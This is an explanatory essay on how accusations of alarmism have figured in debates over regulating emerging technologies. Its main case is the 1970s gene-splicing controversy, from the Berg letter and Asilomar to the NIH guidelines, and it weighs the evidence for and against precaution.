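# How Charges of Alarmism Have Shaped Debates About Regulating Emerging Technologies

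## What does it mean to call a warning alarmist?

To call a warning alarmist is to claim that the person giving it exaggerates a risk out of fear, ignorance or self-interest, and so obstructs progress. The charge has been made in public disputes about biotechnology since the 1970s, including those over gene splicing, genetically modified crops, stem cells and research on dangerous germs, and is now made in arguments about artificial intelligence. It is directed at safety advocates, meaning any scientists or laypeople who ask for study, limits or a pause because they suspect a risk. Critics of precaution make the charge because they think such limits are unfounded or do more harm than good.

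An exchange from the gene-splicing dispute illustrates the charge of alarmism. In June 1976 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff asked in the journal *Science* whether a few curious and ambitious scientists had any right to override the wisdom of millions of years of evolution. Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist who had helped to invent the technique, replied in the same journal eight months later, in "Recombinant DNA: Fact and Fiction", that evolutionary wisdom had also produced bubonic plague and smallpox. This was a good answer to the belief that evolution is wise, but it didn't address whether a particular bacterium carrying a particular foreign gene could make someone ill. Cohen had to argue that point separately, on the ground that the hazards were still speculative.

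Recombinant DNA, the subject of that quarrel, is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Researchers use enzymes to cut out a gene and splice it into a small ring of DNA, then put the ring into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides. Manufacturers make human insulin this way. People worried because the usual host, *E. coli*, is a species that lives in the human gut, and an escaped microbe can multiply. A GM crop is a plant altered by the same methods. Some maize, for instance, carries a bacterial gene whose protein kills certain caterpillars. A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity while people assess its risks. Governments can impose one, or researchers can agree to it among themselves, as they did in 1974 for some gene-splicing experiments.

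### Five claims in one

Someone who calls a warning alarmist may be asserting any or all of the following:

- The risk is not real, or is much smaller than the warning suggests.
- The fear comes from emotion or ignorance.
- The motive is suspect: money, publicity, a political cause.
- The restriction will cost innovation.
- Others will go ahead anyway.

One claim in a charge of alarmism can be true even when all the others are false. Suppose a factory chemist finds that a solvent causes cancer, reports it with careful data and nothing to gain, and points to a substitute that is just as cheap and works just as well. If the country next door keeps making the solvent, the only true part of the charge is that others have gone ahead anyway.

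Real cases are messier but show the same thing. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories, counts asbestos among "beneficial technologies" whose hazards turned out to be grave. Giving it up early would have meant losing some benefits, but the risk was real. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that European farmers invoke precaution to hold off American competitors who grow more GM crops. That motive is a reason to distrust the farmers, but it has no bearing on whether the crops harm anyone.

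Claims about emotion and motive concern the speaker, while the other claims concern the world. A speaker's emotion and motives matter when listeners cannot check the data and must take a warning on trust, but then they matter just as much for anyone offering reassurance. Much of the rhetoric is personal in this way. *Over-precautionary tales* (2002), a review of the Agency's casebook in Prospect, ran under the line that precaution represents "the cowardice of a pampered society". That line is about a society's character, so a reader could agree with it and still want asbestos banned.

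The argument that a restriction will reduce innovation is also in some tension with the argument that others will go ahead anyway. If rivals take up the abandoned work, the world loses less invention, although the country that held back may lose an industry. A critic who makes both arguments should say whose innovation would suffer.

### Weak and strong precaution

Safety advocates often appeal to the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full proof of harm is no reason to delay protective measures. The standard wording of its weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which states that when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This version is modest because it covers only grave threats and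 cost-effective measures, and does not specify who bears the burden of proof.

The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. Environmentalists, scientists and officials who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 declared that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". They also dropped the requirement that the threatened damage be serious or irreversible. Some advocates went further. In 2002, in testimony on cloning and genetic modification to a US Senate subcommittee, the president of Friends of the Earth described the principle as blocking a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

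Sunstein, who collected these versions, also reported a finer scale by the legal scholar Richard Stewart. Under the mildest version, uncertainty does not rule out regulation. Under the next, regulators set limits with a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found harm. A stricter version requires the best available technology for any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm, and the strictest prohibits such activities. Both make an exception if proponents show that there is no appreciable risk. Sunstein did not object to the weak versions, calling them a truism that is useful against private groups who demand unambiguous evidence of harm before anyone acts. Criticism of "the precautionary principle" is therefore vague unless it specifies which version it addresses.

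### The case against precaution

Four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist*, that trying to eliminate risk makes people less safe. People learn by trying things, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because somebody put up with the early ones. A rule that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error stops this learning, so existing hazards stay uncorrected. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have passed such a rule. Proving that no harm will occur is also expensive, because innovators must rule out one hypothetical after another, and only large organisations can afford to. Society ends up with fewer kinds of technology and fewer spare resources when something unexpected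 happens.

Wildavsky's alternative was resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur, as opposed to anticipation, the attempt to prevent them. The letter calls for a balance between the two. Wildavsky would have guarded against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and would even have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy supply. *Searching for Safety*, the 1988 book that developed the idea, also accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

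Wildavsky's argument for trial and error depends on errors that people can notice in time and survive. With asbestos, the harms appeared too late for people to learn much from them. According to the European Environment Agency's casebook, the first clear and credible warning came in 1898, but because the cancer asbestos causes takes decades to appear, many thousands of Europeans were still expected to die of it in the half-century after 2001. How far Wildavsky's argument applies to a given technology therefore depends on how quickly its harms appear and whether anyone can undo them.

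Sunstein made a more logical objection, later expanded in the 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all". Every course, including regulation and inaction, carries some risk to health or the environment. If a government bans a crop that makes its own insecticide, for example, farmers may keep spraying. Applied consistently, the principle would rule out both the crop and the ban. It seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks, which Sunstein attributed to known habits of mind. People feel losses more keenly than equal gains, judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and dwell on how bad an outcome would be while neglecting how likely it is. They also overlook the side effects of regulation and tend to believe that nature is benign, a belief Cohen had mocked in Chargaff.

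In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), Adam Thierer developed such points into a general account of how alarm becomes law. He defines a "technopanic" as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially to their use by the young. Technopanics rely mainly on "threat inflation", a term from foreign policy studies for elites' attempts to stir up more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". Thierer argues that panics make citizens suspicious of one another, distract from worse dangers, and leave the public less willing to believe the next warning. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article that touches on AI policy, still uses this argument, citing Thierer in contending that "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification" more often than not.

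Nobody can apply the definition of threat inflation to a warning until someone has done the disinterested analysis, and by then the label adds little. Thierer's examples come mostly from online child safety, privacy and cybersecurity, where mistakes are often but not always recoverable. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, privacy advocates tried to stop it from matching advertisements to the text of messages. Lawmakers did not act, and by mid-2012 about 425 million people used the service. That is decent evidence that a ban would have deprived people of something they wanted, but weaker evidence that the privacy worry was unfounded, since people accept many services whose drawbacks they dislike. Thierer acknowledged that prohibition is sometimes right, and gave private ownership of uranium as the example.

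### The shape of the argument

In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that grew into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) identified three stock objections that people have raised against reform since the French Revolution. The perversity thesis is that a reform will have the opposite of its intended effect. The futility thesis is that it will change nothing that matters. The jeopardy thesis is that the reform, though perhaps desirable in itself, would do too much harm, typically by endangering some earlier achievement.

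The charge of alarmism draws on all three of Hirschman's theses. The claim that others will go ahead anyway is a futility argument. The claim that a restriction will reduce innovation is a jeopardy argument; *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), which revisits Hirschman's scheme, names economic growth among the goals a reform may be said to endanger. Wildavsky's thesis that avoiding risk makes people less safe is a perversity argument. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has sorted arguments against constitutional precautions under the same headings. Hirschman remarked that perversity and futility are hard to argue together, since a measure cannot both backfire sharply and have no effect, and that different critics therefore tend to make them.

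An argument can follow a familiar pattern and still be right. Hirschman called the perversity thesis devastating "if true", and said that liberals and progressives also use it when they are out of power. Safety advocates have a stock argument of their own. Looking back on the book in The American Prospect, Hirschman told reformers that the claim they could most easily give up was "the alarmist claim that disaster is upon us" unless their measure passes. Hirschman thought they should argue that a policy is right and just, without invoking imaginary disasters. This advice fits welfare reform better than it fits a safety rule, whose whole justification is the harm it may prevent. Still, it points to a real fault in some warnings, which use urgency to cut off questions about what a measure would do.

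### The reply from defenders of precaution

Andy Stirling (2016), a science policy scholar at the University of Sussex and an editor of the 2001 casebook, complained that writers on the precautionary principle often use "colourful rhetoric" and pay little attention to the form precaution takes in particular settings. Thierer's article, for example, defines the principle as keeping innovations from the public until developers can prove that they will cause no harm, which is close to the Friends of the Earth version but very different from Rio's. Friends of the Earth did take that position, though, so the critics were responding to a real view.

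In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee offered a working definition of precaution meant to answer the charge that it leads to paralysis. His definition justifies action against potentially serious or irreversible threats under uncertainty, provided the evidence is strong enough for the particular case and "the pros and cons of action and inaction" have been weighed. This meets Sunstein's objection because it counts the risks of acting. It also gives up much of what distinguished the strong principle. The two sides disagree less here than their language suggests, since Sunstein found the European Commission's similar version largely sensible.

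Noah Sachs (2011) defended the strong precautionary principle in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. Sachs argued that putting the burden of proof on firms sends them a clear message that they must research the health and environmental risks of their products. As Sunstein acknowledged, the effect of this burden depends largely on what firms have to show. No product could be approved if firms had to prove that no harm is possible. Running specified tests and meeting a set standard is demanding but manageable, and drug companies already do something similar whenever they seek approval for a new medicine.

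### What evidence would bear on the charge

Finding out whether the risk is real takes studies capable of detecting the harm if it exists, and those studies need funding. Gee reported that over two decades the European Union spent about 3 per cent of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on looking for hazards. That is still some €850 million, but a failure to find harm means more after a long search than after a short one. Even the fact that no harm occurred can be weak evidence that a warning was wrong. Sunstein held that a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, and after a correct warning of that kind, the deaths would nearly always not occur. Showing that such a warning was mistaken requires knowing why the harm could not occur, or why it was far less likely than the warning implied.

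One way to test the claim that alarm comes from emotion or ignorance is to see whether people worry less as they learn more. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky, both critics of precaution, reported surveys in which knowledge of a technology's known hazards did not determine how dangerous people thought it was. Trust in institutions and how people described their own politics predicted their views better, among experts as well as laypeople. If that is right, ignorance is a poor general explanation of fear, and confidence in a technology needs explaining as much as fear does.

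Evidence of motive includes funding records, internal documents that contradict public statements, and what a person stood to lose by speaking. The motives of both sides need examining. Gee described how the makers of leaded petrol held a virtual monopoly on research into their product from 1925 until the 1970s, which left regulators dependent on an interested party for evidence.

Lost innovation is the hardest to measure, because researchers must estimate what would have happened without the restriction. They can compare countries that restricted a technology with similar ones that did not, or track patents, product approvals and field trials (test plantings of new crops, which need official permission) before and after a rule. A fall in activity after a rule is not enough to show that the rule caused it, since markets and scientific fashion change too. Researchers also have to weigh the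 harm avoided against the products lost.

Work that moves abroad or speeds up there after one country stops would be evidence that others will go ahead. The claim fails if other countries copy the restriction or lack the skills and equipment to take over. If the work does move, it matters whether the danger stays with those who chose to accept it. A toxic solvent harms mainly the people near the factory, while a contagious microbe can spread back across the border.

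## How were the scientists who paused gene splicing answered?

The scientists who asked for a pause in gene splicing in 1974 included the inventors of the technique, so it was hard to dismiss their warning as ignorant. Some colleagues still called it an overreaction. By 1977 politicians and activists had taken up the warning, and some of the scientists who had given it were complaining about hysteria.

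### The warning

The dispute began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning in 1971. Berg hoped to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, also wanted to see whether the virus's genes would multiply inside *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. When Mertz described the plan on a summer course, her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object to putting such genes into "a bug that grows in your gut". Fredrickson (1991), who ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for most of the controversy, writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed that part of the work.

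Some reassuring evidence already existed from the several million people who had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40. In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists together to discuss tumour viruses, and they found no sign that the vaccine had changed cancer rates, though a firm answer would need a fuller study. At that meeting Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for controlling cancer. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that he couldn't accept those deaths so easily, since the victims might have no connection with the research.

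Later that year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made splicing so simple that, in Berg's words, it was "possible for anybody to do anything". Biologists at a conference in June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. Before Berg's committee had proposed any restrictions, Paul Marks, who headed the Academy's medical division, said that he worried as much about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" as about the hazards.

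The Berg letter came out in July 1974 with eleven signatories, including Cohen, Boyer and Watson. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also urged care in splicing other animal DNA, asked the NIH to draw up guidelines, and proposed an international meeting. Other gene splicing could continue. The signatories claimed only that nobody could yet say whether the deferred experiments were dangerous.

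Laboratories around the world complied with the moratorium, with some grumbling. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with real epidemics, wished that the Americans had worded their appeal "less pompously". Others suspected the Americans' motives. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague say that the Americans would go on exploring their early results while the moratorium kept everyone else out. The scientists who called for the moratorium had also bound themselves to it, which counts against that theory.

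### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. One of the expert panels proposed an elaborate scheme of safety classes. Anderson demanded that its members raise their hands if they had ever handled organisms capable of causing an epidemic, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. His criticism was fair, because most molecular biologists knew little about infectious disease. He and a colleague had also brought experimental evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass spliced DNA to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson concedes that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb such arguments.

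Watson then called for ending the moratorium without imposing the panel's restrictions. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organisers, immediately asked what had changed in the six months since he had signed the letter, and very little had. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair in the magazine Distillations, reports Watson's complaint that nobody could even measure the risks. That was as good a reason to doubt any assurance that the research was safe as it was to doubt the panel's categories.

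On the last morning the organisers asked for a show of hands on a provisional statement. Only four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen protested that he hadn't seen the final wording. Everyone else agreed to restart the work under precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, including weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the NIH turned these precautions into guidelines for the researchers it funded.

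Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and himself a "jackass" for signing. In 1977 he wrote that the affair was "hopelessly overblown" and a "tactical mistake". Of these complaints, only "overblown" is about the danger, and there was more evidence for it by 1977 than when he began making such complaints.

### Cambridge takes it up

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory at P3, the second highest of the four containment levels. Several of its own biologists objected, and a Boston newspaper ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard". In the story, the chair of Harvard's biohazards committee tried to play down any special danger to the city. He said visitors came to Harvard from all over, so if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world". Scheffler (2025) points out in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that this seemed to imply a risk to the whole community.

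The article reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who told the press that the scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster. "Is this the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream?" he asked. Vellucci had baited Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. Of the people in this story, he comes closest to being an alarmist with a political motive. But at the council's hearings he also reasonably asked whether the work would be safer in a remote maximum-security laboratory than in a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most densely populated cities.

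The council halted the higher-risk experiments, at first for three months, and appointed a review board of residents with no stake in the research, among them a nurse, a social worker and an engineer. The board visited laboratories and heard at least 75 hours of testimony. One member, Sheldon Krimsky, later complained that many of the scientists' assurances rested on analogy and on extrapolation from very little data. In January 1977 the board nevertheless recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with additions such as monitoring for escaped organisms and a city biohazards committee. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the idea that laypeople were too frightened or ignorant to judge. The council came closer to a ban. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an essay by two members of the left-wing group Science for the People, reports that a proposal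 to prohibit P3 and P4 work indefinitely failed by six votes to five.

While the board was sitting, a Harvard biologist answered the charge of alarmism in a public debate, which The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (1976) printed. "We who are worried are constantly being told, 'you're just having bad dreams,'" the speaker said, and asked what the molecular biologists had been talking about for three years if that was so. Molecular biologists had indeed worried too, but that didn't show they were right. For more concrete evidence, the speaker cited the Army's germ laboratories at Fort Detrick, where there had been 423 infections and three deaths in 25 years under the most careful containment. The speaker added that Harvard's biology building was full of ants that nobody could get rid of, although the guidelines required insect control. Fort Detrick worked with known pathogens,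 however, so its record showed that containment could fail, but not whether anything that escaped from a gene-splicing laboratory would make people ill.

### Objections that were not about laboratory safety

For many critics, the escaping microbe was only part of the problem. Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, appeared on television with Berg in March 1977 and called gene splicing an "invitation for abuse" that could lead to the genetic engineering of people. He said the issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". Mertz, too, had worried about eugenics in 1971. The public had been reading about redesigned human beings since the 1960s. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how many people saw recombinant DNA as the arrival of what they had read about, although the researchers had quite different aims.

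George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, argued that society could fight cancer more effectively by removing carcinogens from the environment than by studying genes. In replying to Erwin Chargaff's appeal to evolutionary wisdom, Cohen overlooked Chargaff's objection to counteracting that wisdom "irreversibly". The objection had merit, because a living thing is hard to remove once it has spread.

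Park and Thacher set out the fullest political case. They thought the eventual uses of the technique, rather than a laboratory accident, were "probably the gravest threat". They argued that engineered crops would not end hunger, because the high-yielding varieties of the Green Revolution had not fed the hungry. Employers might treat a worker's vulnerability to a chemical as a genetic defect instead of removing the chemical. They also pointed out that those offering reassurance had a stake in the technique. Most members of the panel that wrote the NIH guidelines were using it or planning to, and some of the panel's advisers had commercial interests in it. Scientists' careers depended on exploiting discoveries quickly, so they faced a different balance of risks and benefits from people living nearby.

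This was a serious argument about who should decide, but some of its predictions were speculative, and its point about interests could not settle whether K-12 was safe. Park and Thacher admitted that politically progressive experts would not necessarily have more reliable technical opinions.

The organisers of Asilomar had left nearly all of this out. Science for the People sent the conference an open letter calling for public participation and for the moratorium to continue until that was arranged, but the participants did not formally discuss it. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not there. The historian Matthew Cobb argues in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025) that Meselson's presence would have deepened the discussion of the threat of biological weapons in particular.

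### Kooks, hysterics and doomsayers

As the argument spread, the language became harsher. Time's *Doomsday*, from 1977, reports that Watson called the critics "kooks" and "incompetents". Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, said that people who warned of a runaway germ were "either hysterics or are trying to wreck a whole new field of research". He argued that microbiologists had long handled contagious germs safely and that a harmless microbe could not easily become dangerous. He was confident enough to offer to drink recombinant DNA. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason the same year, blamed "political demagogues and professional doomsayers" for exploiting a responsible act of caution.

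Berg was in a more awkward position, because he spent much of 1977 opposing laws that his own warning had helped to prompt. In a letter to a California legislator he wrote that the matter had become "politicized, charged with hysteria, and riddled with intrigue, distrust, and cynicism". He told Congress that controls on the content and methods of research would "stultify the creativity and initiative" behind the discovery. He could consistently ask colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment and then oppose a federal licensing system. But "hysteria" was a poor description of what Wald and Signer were saying, and Berg dismissed Signer's arguments as "facetious". Distillations sides with Berg and calls Signer "smug". Asked on television whether he regretted speaking out, Berg said that it had been right at the time and that he didn't know what he would do if he had to choose again.

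Opponents of regulation also raised alarms. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned that if regulation went far enough "science could be shattered". A senior biologist said that the main Senate bill smacked of Lysenkoism, the state-imposed doctrine that had wrecked genetics in the Soviet Union. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby, also invoked Nazi Germany. These warnings were at least as speculative as the ones about *E. coli*, but nobody involved seems to have called them hysterical.

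### How the bills failed

By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Scientists most feared Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, which would have created an 11-member national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories. It would also have allowed inspections, penalties of up to $10,000 a day for violations, and stricter state and local rules.

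In June 1977, 137 scientists attending the same annual conference that had raised the alarm in 1973 signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill, and a majority now said publicly that the earlier warnings had been exaggerated. In *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, Fields reported two different arguments from Harlyn Halvorson, a microbiologist who led much of the lobbying. Halvorson said four years of experiments had shown that inserted DNA left the host bacteria no more able to cause disease, and sometimes less so. He also objected that the local committees proposed in the bill would give "too much authority to lay people". This second objection did not depend on what the experiments had found.

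Lobbying also worked in New York State, where the governor vetoed a restrictive bill in the summer of 1977 as an infringement of academic freedom. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) credits the veto to "furious lobbying" by biologists such as Norton Zinder, who had helped to organise Asilomar.

After Cambridge, some universities and drug companies on the scientists' side decided that a federal law would suit them if it overrode local ones. Harvard lobbied hard for such a clause, and a congressional aide called the resulting House bill "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form", according to *Playing to Win*, a Harvard Crimson article of March 1978. A House committee approved the bill that month. Kennedy had withdrawn support for his own bill in September 1977 in the face of the scientists' opposition. Burke Zimmerman, a House staff member who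 worked on a milder bill, complained in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that some scientists had assumed that any federal involvement must mean repression. That bill would only have extended the NIH's safety guidelines to private companies, which they did not cover. None of the bills became law.

### What the evidence settled

Three scientific meetings changed scientists' assessment of the risks. In August 1976, specialists in gut bacteria met in Bethesda, Maryland. In June 1977, a larger group met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that splicing would not turn the K-12 laboratory strain into a dangerous gut pathogen. The strain came from a patient in the 1920s, and after fifty years in laboratories it was badly suited to life in people. In January 1978, American and European virologists met in Ascot, England, to discuss the animal virus experiments that had started the controversy. They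 concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and usually less risky.

The participants say the fear faded because this evidence accumulated. In February 1978, Berg drafted an update to his 1974 letter, noting that more than 250 studies had produced "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because researchers had done much of the work under the precautions the critics wanted. The biological argument about K-12 is better evidence because it explains why harm was unlikely. It also persuaded people who had taken the risks seriously, such as Roy Curtiss, an Alabama microbiologist who had answered the Berg letter with a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions. By 1977 he regarded gene splicing in K-12 as harmless and wanted the rules for it relaxed (Curtiss 1977).

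Susan Wright, a historian at the University of Michigan, disputes this account. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016), she argues that the issue was settled through social interests, notably those of governments, companies and scientists, and "not through the resolution of technical problems". In her view, scientists reached a consensus partly by concentrating on whether K-12 could start an epidemic, which was the easiest fear to answer. They gave less attention to whether spliced genes might move into hardier bacteria or harm a laboratory worker without spreading further. The chairman of the Falmouth meeting wrote to the NIH in mid-July 1977, and ten days later the *New York Times* ran the headline "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The meeting's proceedings did not come out until the following year.

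Rae Goodell, who studied science journalism at MIT, argued in *How to kill a controversy* that leading scientists helped end the dispute by shaping press coverage, so that the issue faded from the news before critics had received answers.

Wright has a good case about the process. The Ascot meeting did not officially include Britain's regulator, whose board had trade unionists and members of the public on it, and two of the meeting's three organisers were still running the experiments meant to measure the risk. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that European biologists also had a competitive reason to want looser rules. As late as 1979, opponents of further relaxation pointed out that questions raised at Falmouth remained open, and that weakened strains had survived in people better than expected. Still, the optimists were largely right on the narrow question of the hazard that the Berg letter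 had put first, though some of them had said so before they had the data. When European researchers finally tested DNA from a mouse tumour virus, none of their spliced versions was as infectious as the virus's own DNA.

The charge of alarmism seems to have achieved little on its own. Watson made it at Asilomar with little new evidence and lost overwhelmingly. Cambridge's review board heard a politer version in months of expert assurances and added precautions anyway. The mood in Washington changed in 1977, when people who had given the original warning, such as Curtiss and Berg, said that the danger was smaller than they had thought, and backed this with data and a well-organised lobby. They were more credible on this point than Watson could have been.

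The evidence explains only part of the outcome. It justified the lighter rules for K-12 that the NIH adopted at the end of 1978, but it did not show that private companies should be free of rules that bound universities, or that laypeople should have no say. Lobbying more likely explains why proposals to regulate companies and include laypeople failed. The charge of alarmism probably mattered most for the wider objections, about human genetic engineering and who would control and profit from the technique. No experiment on *E. coli* could have answered these objections, and they were easier to ignore once Signer's question and Vellucci's monster had both come to be seen as hysteria. Even there the charge had limited effect, because the main bills dealt with laboratory safety and would have left most of those questions open if they had passed.

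## Did the limits on gene splicing slow the science?

The limits on gene splicing delayed researchers, though probably by two or three years at most, and many of them by much less. It is harder to say whether the delay was worthwhile, because the main benefits people claim for it are that it earned public trust and kept Congress from passing a law to regulate the research.

### How the guidelines worked

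*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes two kinds of barrier in the 1976 guidelines. One was physical containment, which had four levels, P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory was like the ones where hospital technicians grow germs from patients. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations. At P3, air flowed inward through the whole laboratory to keep germs from drifting out. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

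Biological containment meant using organisms that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. The lowest grade, EK1, was the K-12 strain of *E. coli* with an approved vector, the plasmid (a small ring of DNA) or virus that carries the foreign gene into the bacterium. For EK2 and EK3, researchers had to weaken K-12 further, for instance by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile, and send the NIH data on how poorly it survived. The guidelines specified a combination of physical and biological containment for each kind of experiment and prohibited some experiments. Nobody could use a new vector until the NIH's advisory committee reviewed it and the director certified it.

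The rules restricted work with animal DNA the most. In a "shotgun" experiment, a researcher cuts up all of an animal's DNA and clones the pieces without knowing what they contain. A panel at Asilomar had put all such experiments in its highest hazard class, and was most concerned about mammals because their DNA seemed more likely to contain something that could infect people. Fredrickson recalls the dismay of researchers who would now need high-containment laboratories, which were scarce.

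The NIH did not loosen the rules substantially until December 1978, when it lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted those it thought least hazardous. Officials had started drafting the changes in the spring of 1977, then published a 136-page proposal, mailed it to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. The new version also added a procedure for changing the 1976 rules. Anyone could propose an amendment, which the committee would debate in public after at least 30 days for comment. From then until August 1982, the NIH amended the guidelines about every three months, exempting many more kinds of experiment and requiring prior approval for fewer.

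### Estimates of the delay

LeRoy Walters, a Georgetown University ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, gave the usual estimate in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir: Asilomar and the committee together had probably set the research back by two or three years "at the most". He gave no calculation, and he had helped to run the system he was judging, but the dates make his figure plausible. Scientists could do a good deal of gene splicing in the roughly four and a half years between the Berg letter and the revision of December 1978, so the total delay should be well short of that.

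An estimate for the whole field also doesn't show the large differences within it. A researcher moving genes between harmless bacteria might have lost very little time, while one who wanted to clone tumour viruses could have been unable to do so for most of the period.

Walters blamed the strictness of the first rules less than the lack of a procedure for revising them. Because nobody had specified how the guidelines could be changed, a proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the earliest proponents of caution, worried that the committee was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. If Walters is right, the NIH could have avoided some of the delay by including a revision procedure in 1976, without lowering any containment levels.

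Fredrickson himself had a more basic complaint, that the rules adopted at Asilomar severely limited experiments and "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". The experiments that looked most dangerous were the ones that could have shown whether the danger was real. For example, people feared that a bacterium carrying an unknown animal gene would make a harmful protein. Biologists then found that animal genes usually contain extra stretches of DNA, called introns, that animal cells can edit out and bacteria cannot. Most genes taken straight from an animal's chromosomes would therefore make no working protein in K-12. Talbot credits this discovery to studies that used gene splicing. If a moratorium lasting until the risks were known had also stopped such studies, it could have gone on for a very long time.

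A firmer estimate would need a comparison, such as a similar country without restrictions, but Walters observed that the industrialised countries seem to have relaxed their rules roughly in parallel. While the guidelines were in force, scientists got bacteria to make insulin, human growth hormone and interferon, and by 1983 thousands of laboratories were cloning genes. That rules out a crippling delay, but the field might have grown faster without the guidelines.

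The limits also took up people's time, which a list of postponed experiments would not show. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half his working hours on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1978, while also running the NIH. By 1977, according to Distillations, Berg hardly had time for research.

### The insulin race

The race to clone the insulin gene is a good test case because lawyers later reconstructed parts of it almost day by day. In early 1977 the competitors included William Rutter and Howard Goodman's laboratories at the University of California, San Francisco, Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, and a group at the City of Hope hospital in California that worked with the new company Genentech. The San Francisco and Harvard groups began with the rat gene, partly because the rules for human DNA were much stricter.

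Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a presidential commission on bioethics, describes what happened in San Francisco. The best vector available was pBR322, a plasmid built in Herbert Boyer's laboratory there. In mid-January 1977 the NIH committee approved it provisionally, pending more safety data. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard about the approval through a chain of telephone calls and thought it meant he could use the plasmid, but he still needed the director's certification. He and his colleagues learned this at a meeting on 4 February. They went on studying the clones they had already made, and by 2 March Ullrich had confirmed that one of them contained the rat insulin gene.

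On 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. By the team's account, he then cloned the gene again in an older plasmid, pMB9, which the NIH certified on 18 April. The team sent a paper to *Science* on 9 May and announced its success at a press conference two weeks later.

On that account, the violation and its repair delayed the team by about two months, some of which it would have spent writing the paper anyway. If Ullrich had obeyed the rules, he would have begun three months later, in mid-April instead of mid-January. Waiting for pBR322 would have taken until 7 July, nearly six months after the committee's provisional approval. The wait added no safety in this instance. Tests completed in May showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available, and Cook-Deegan calls pMB9 technically inferior and less safe.

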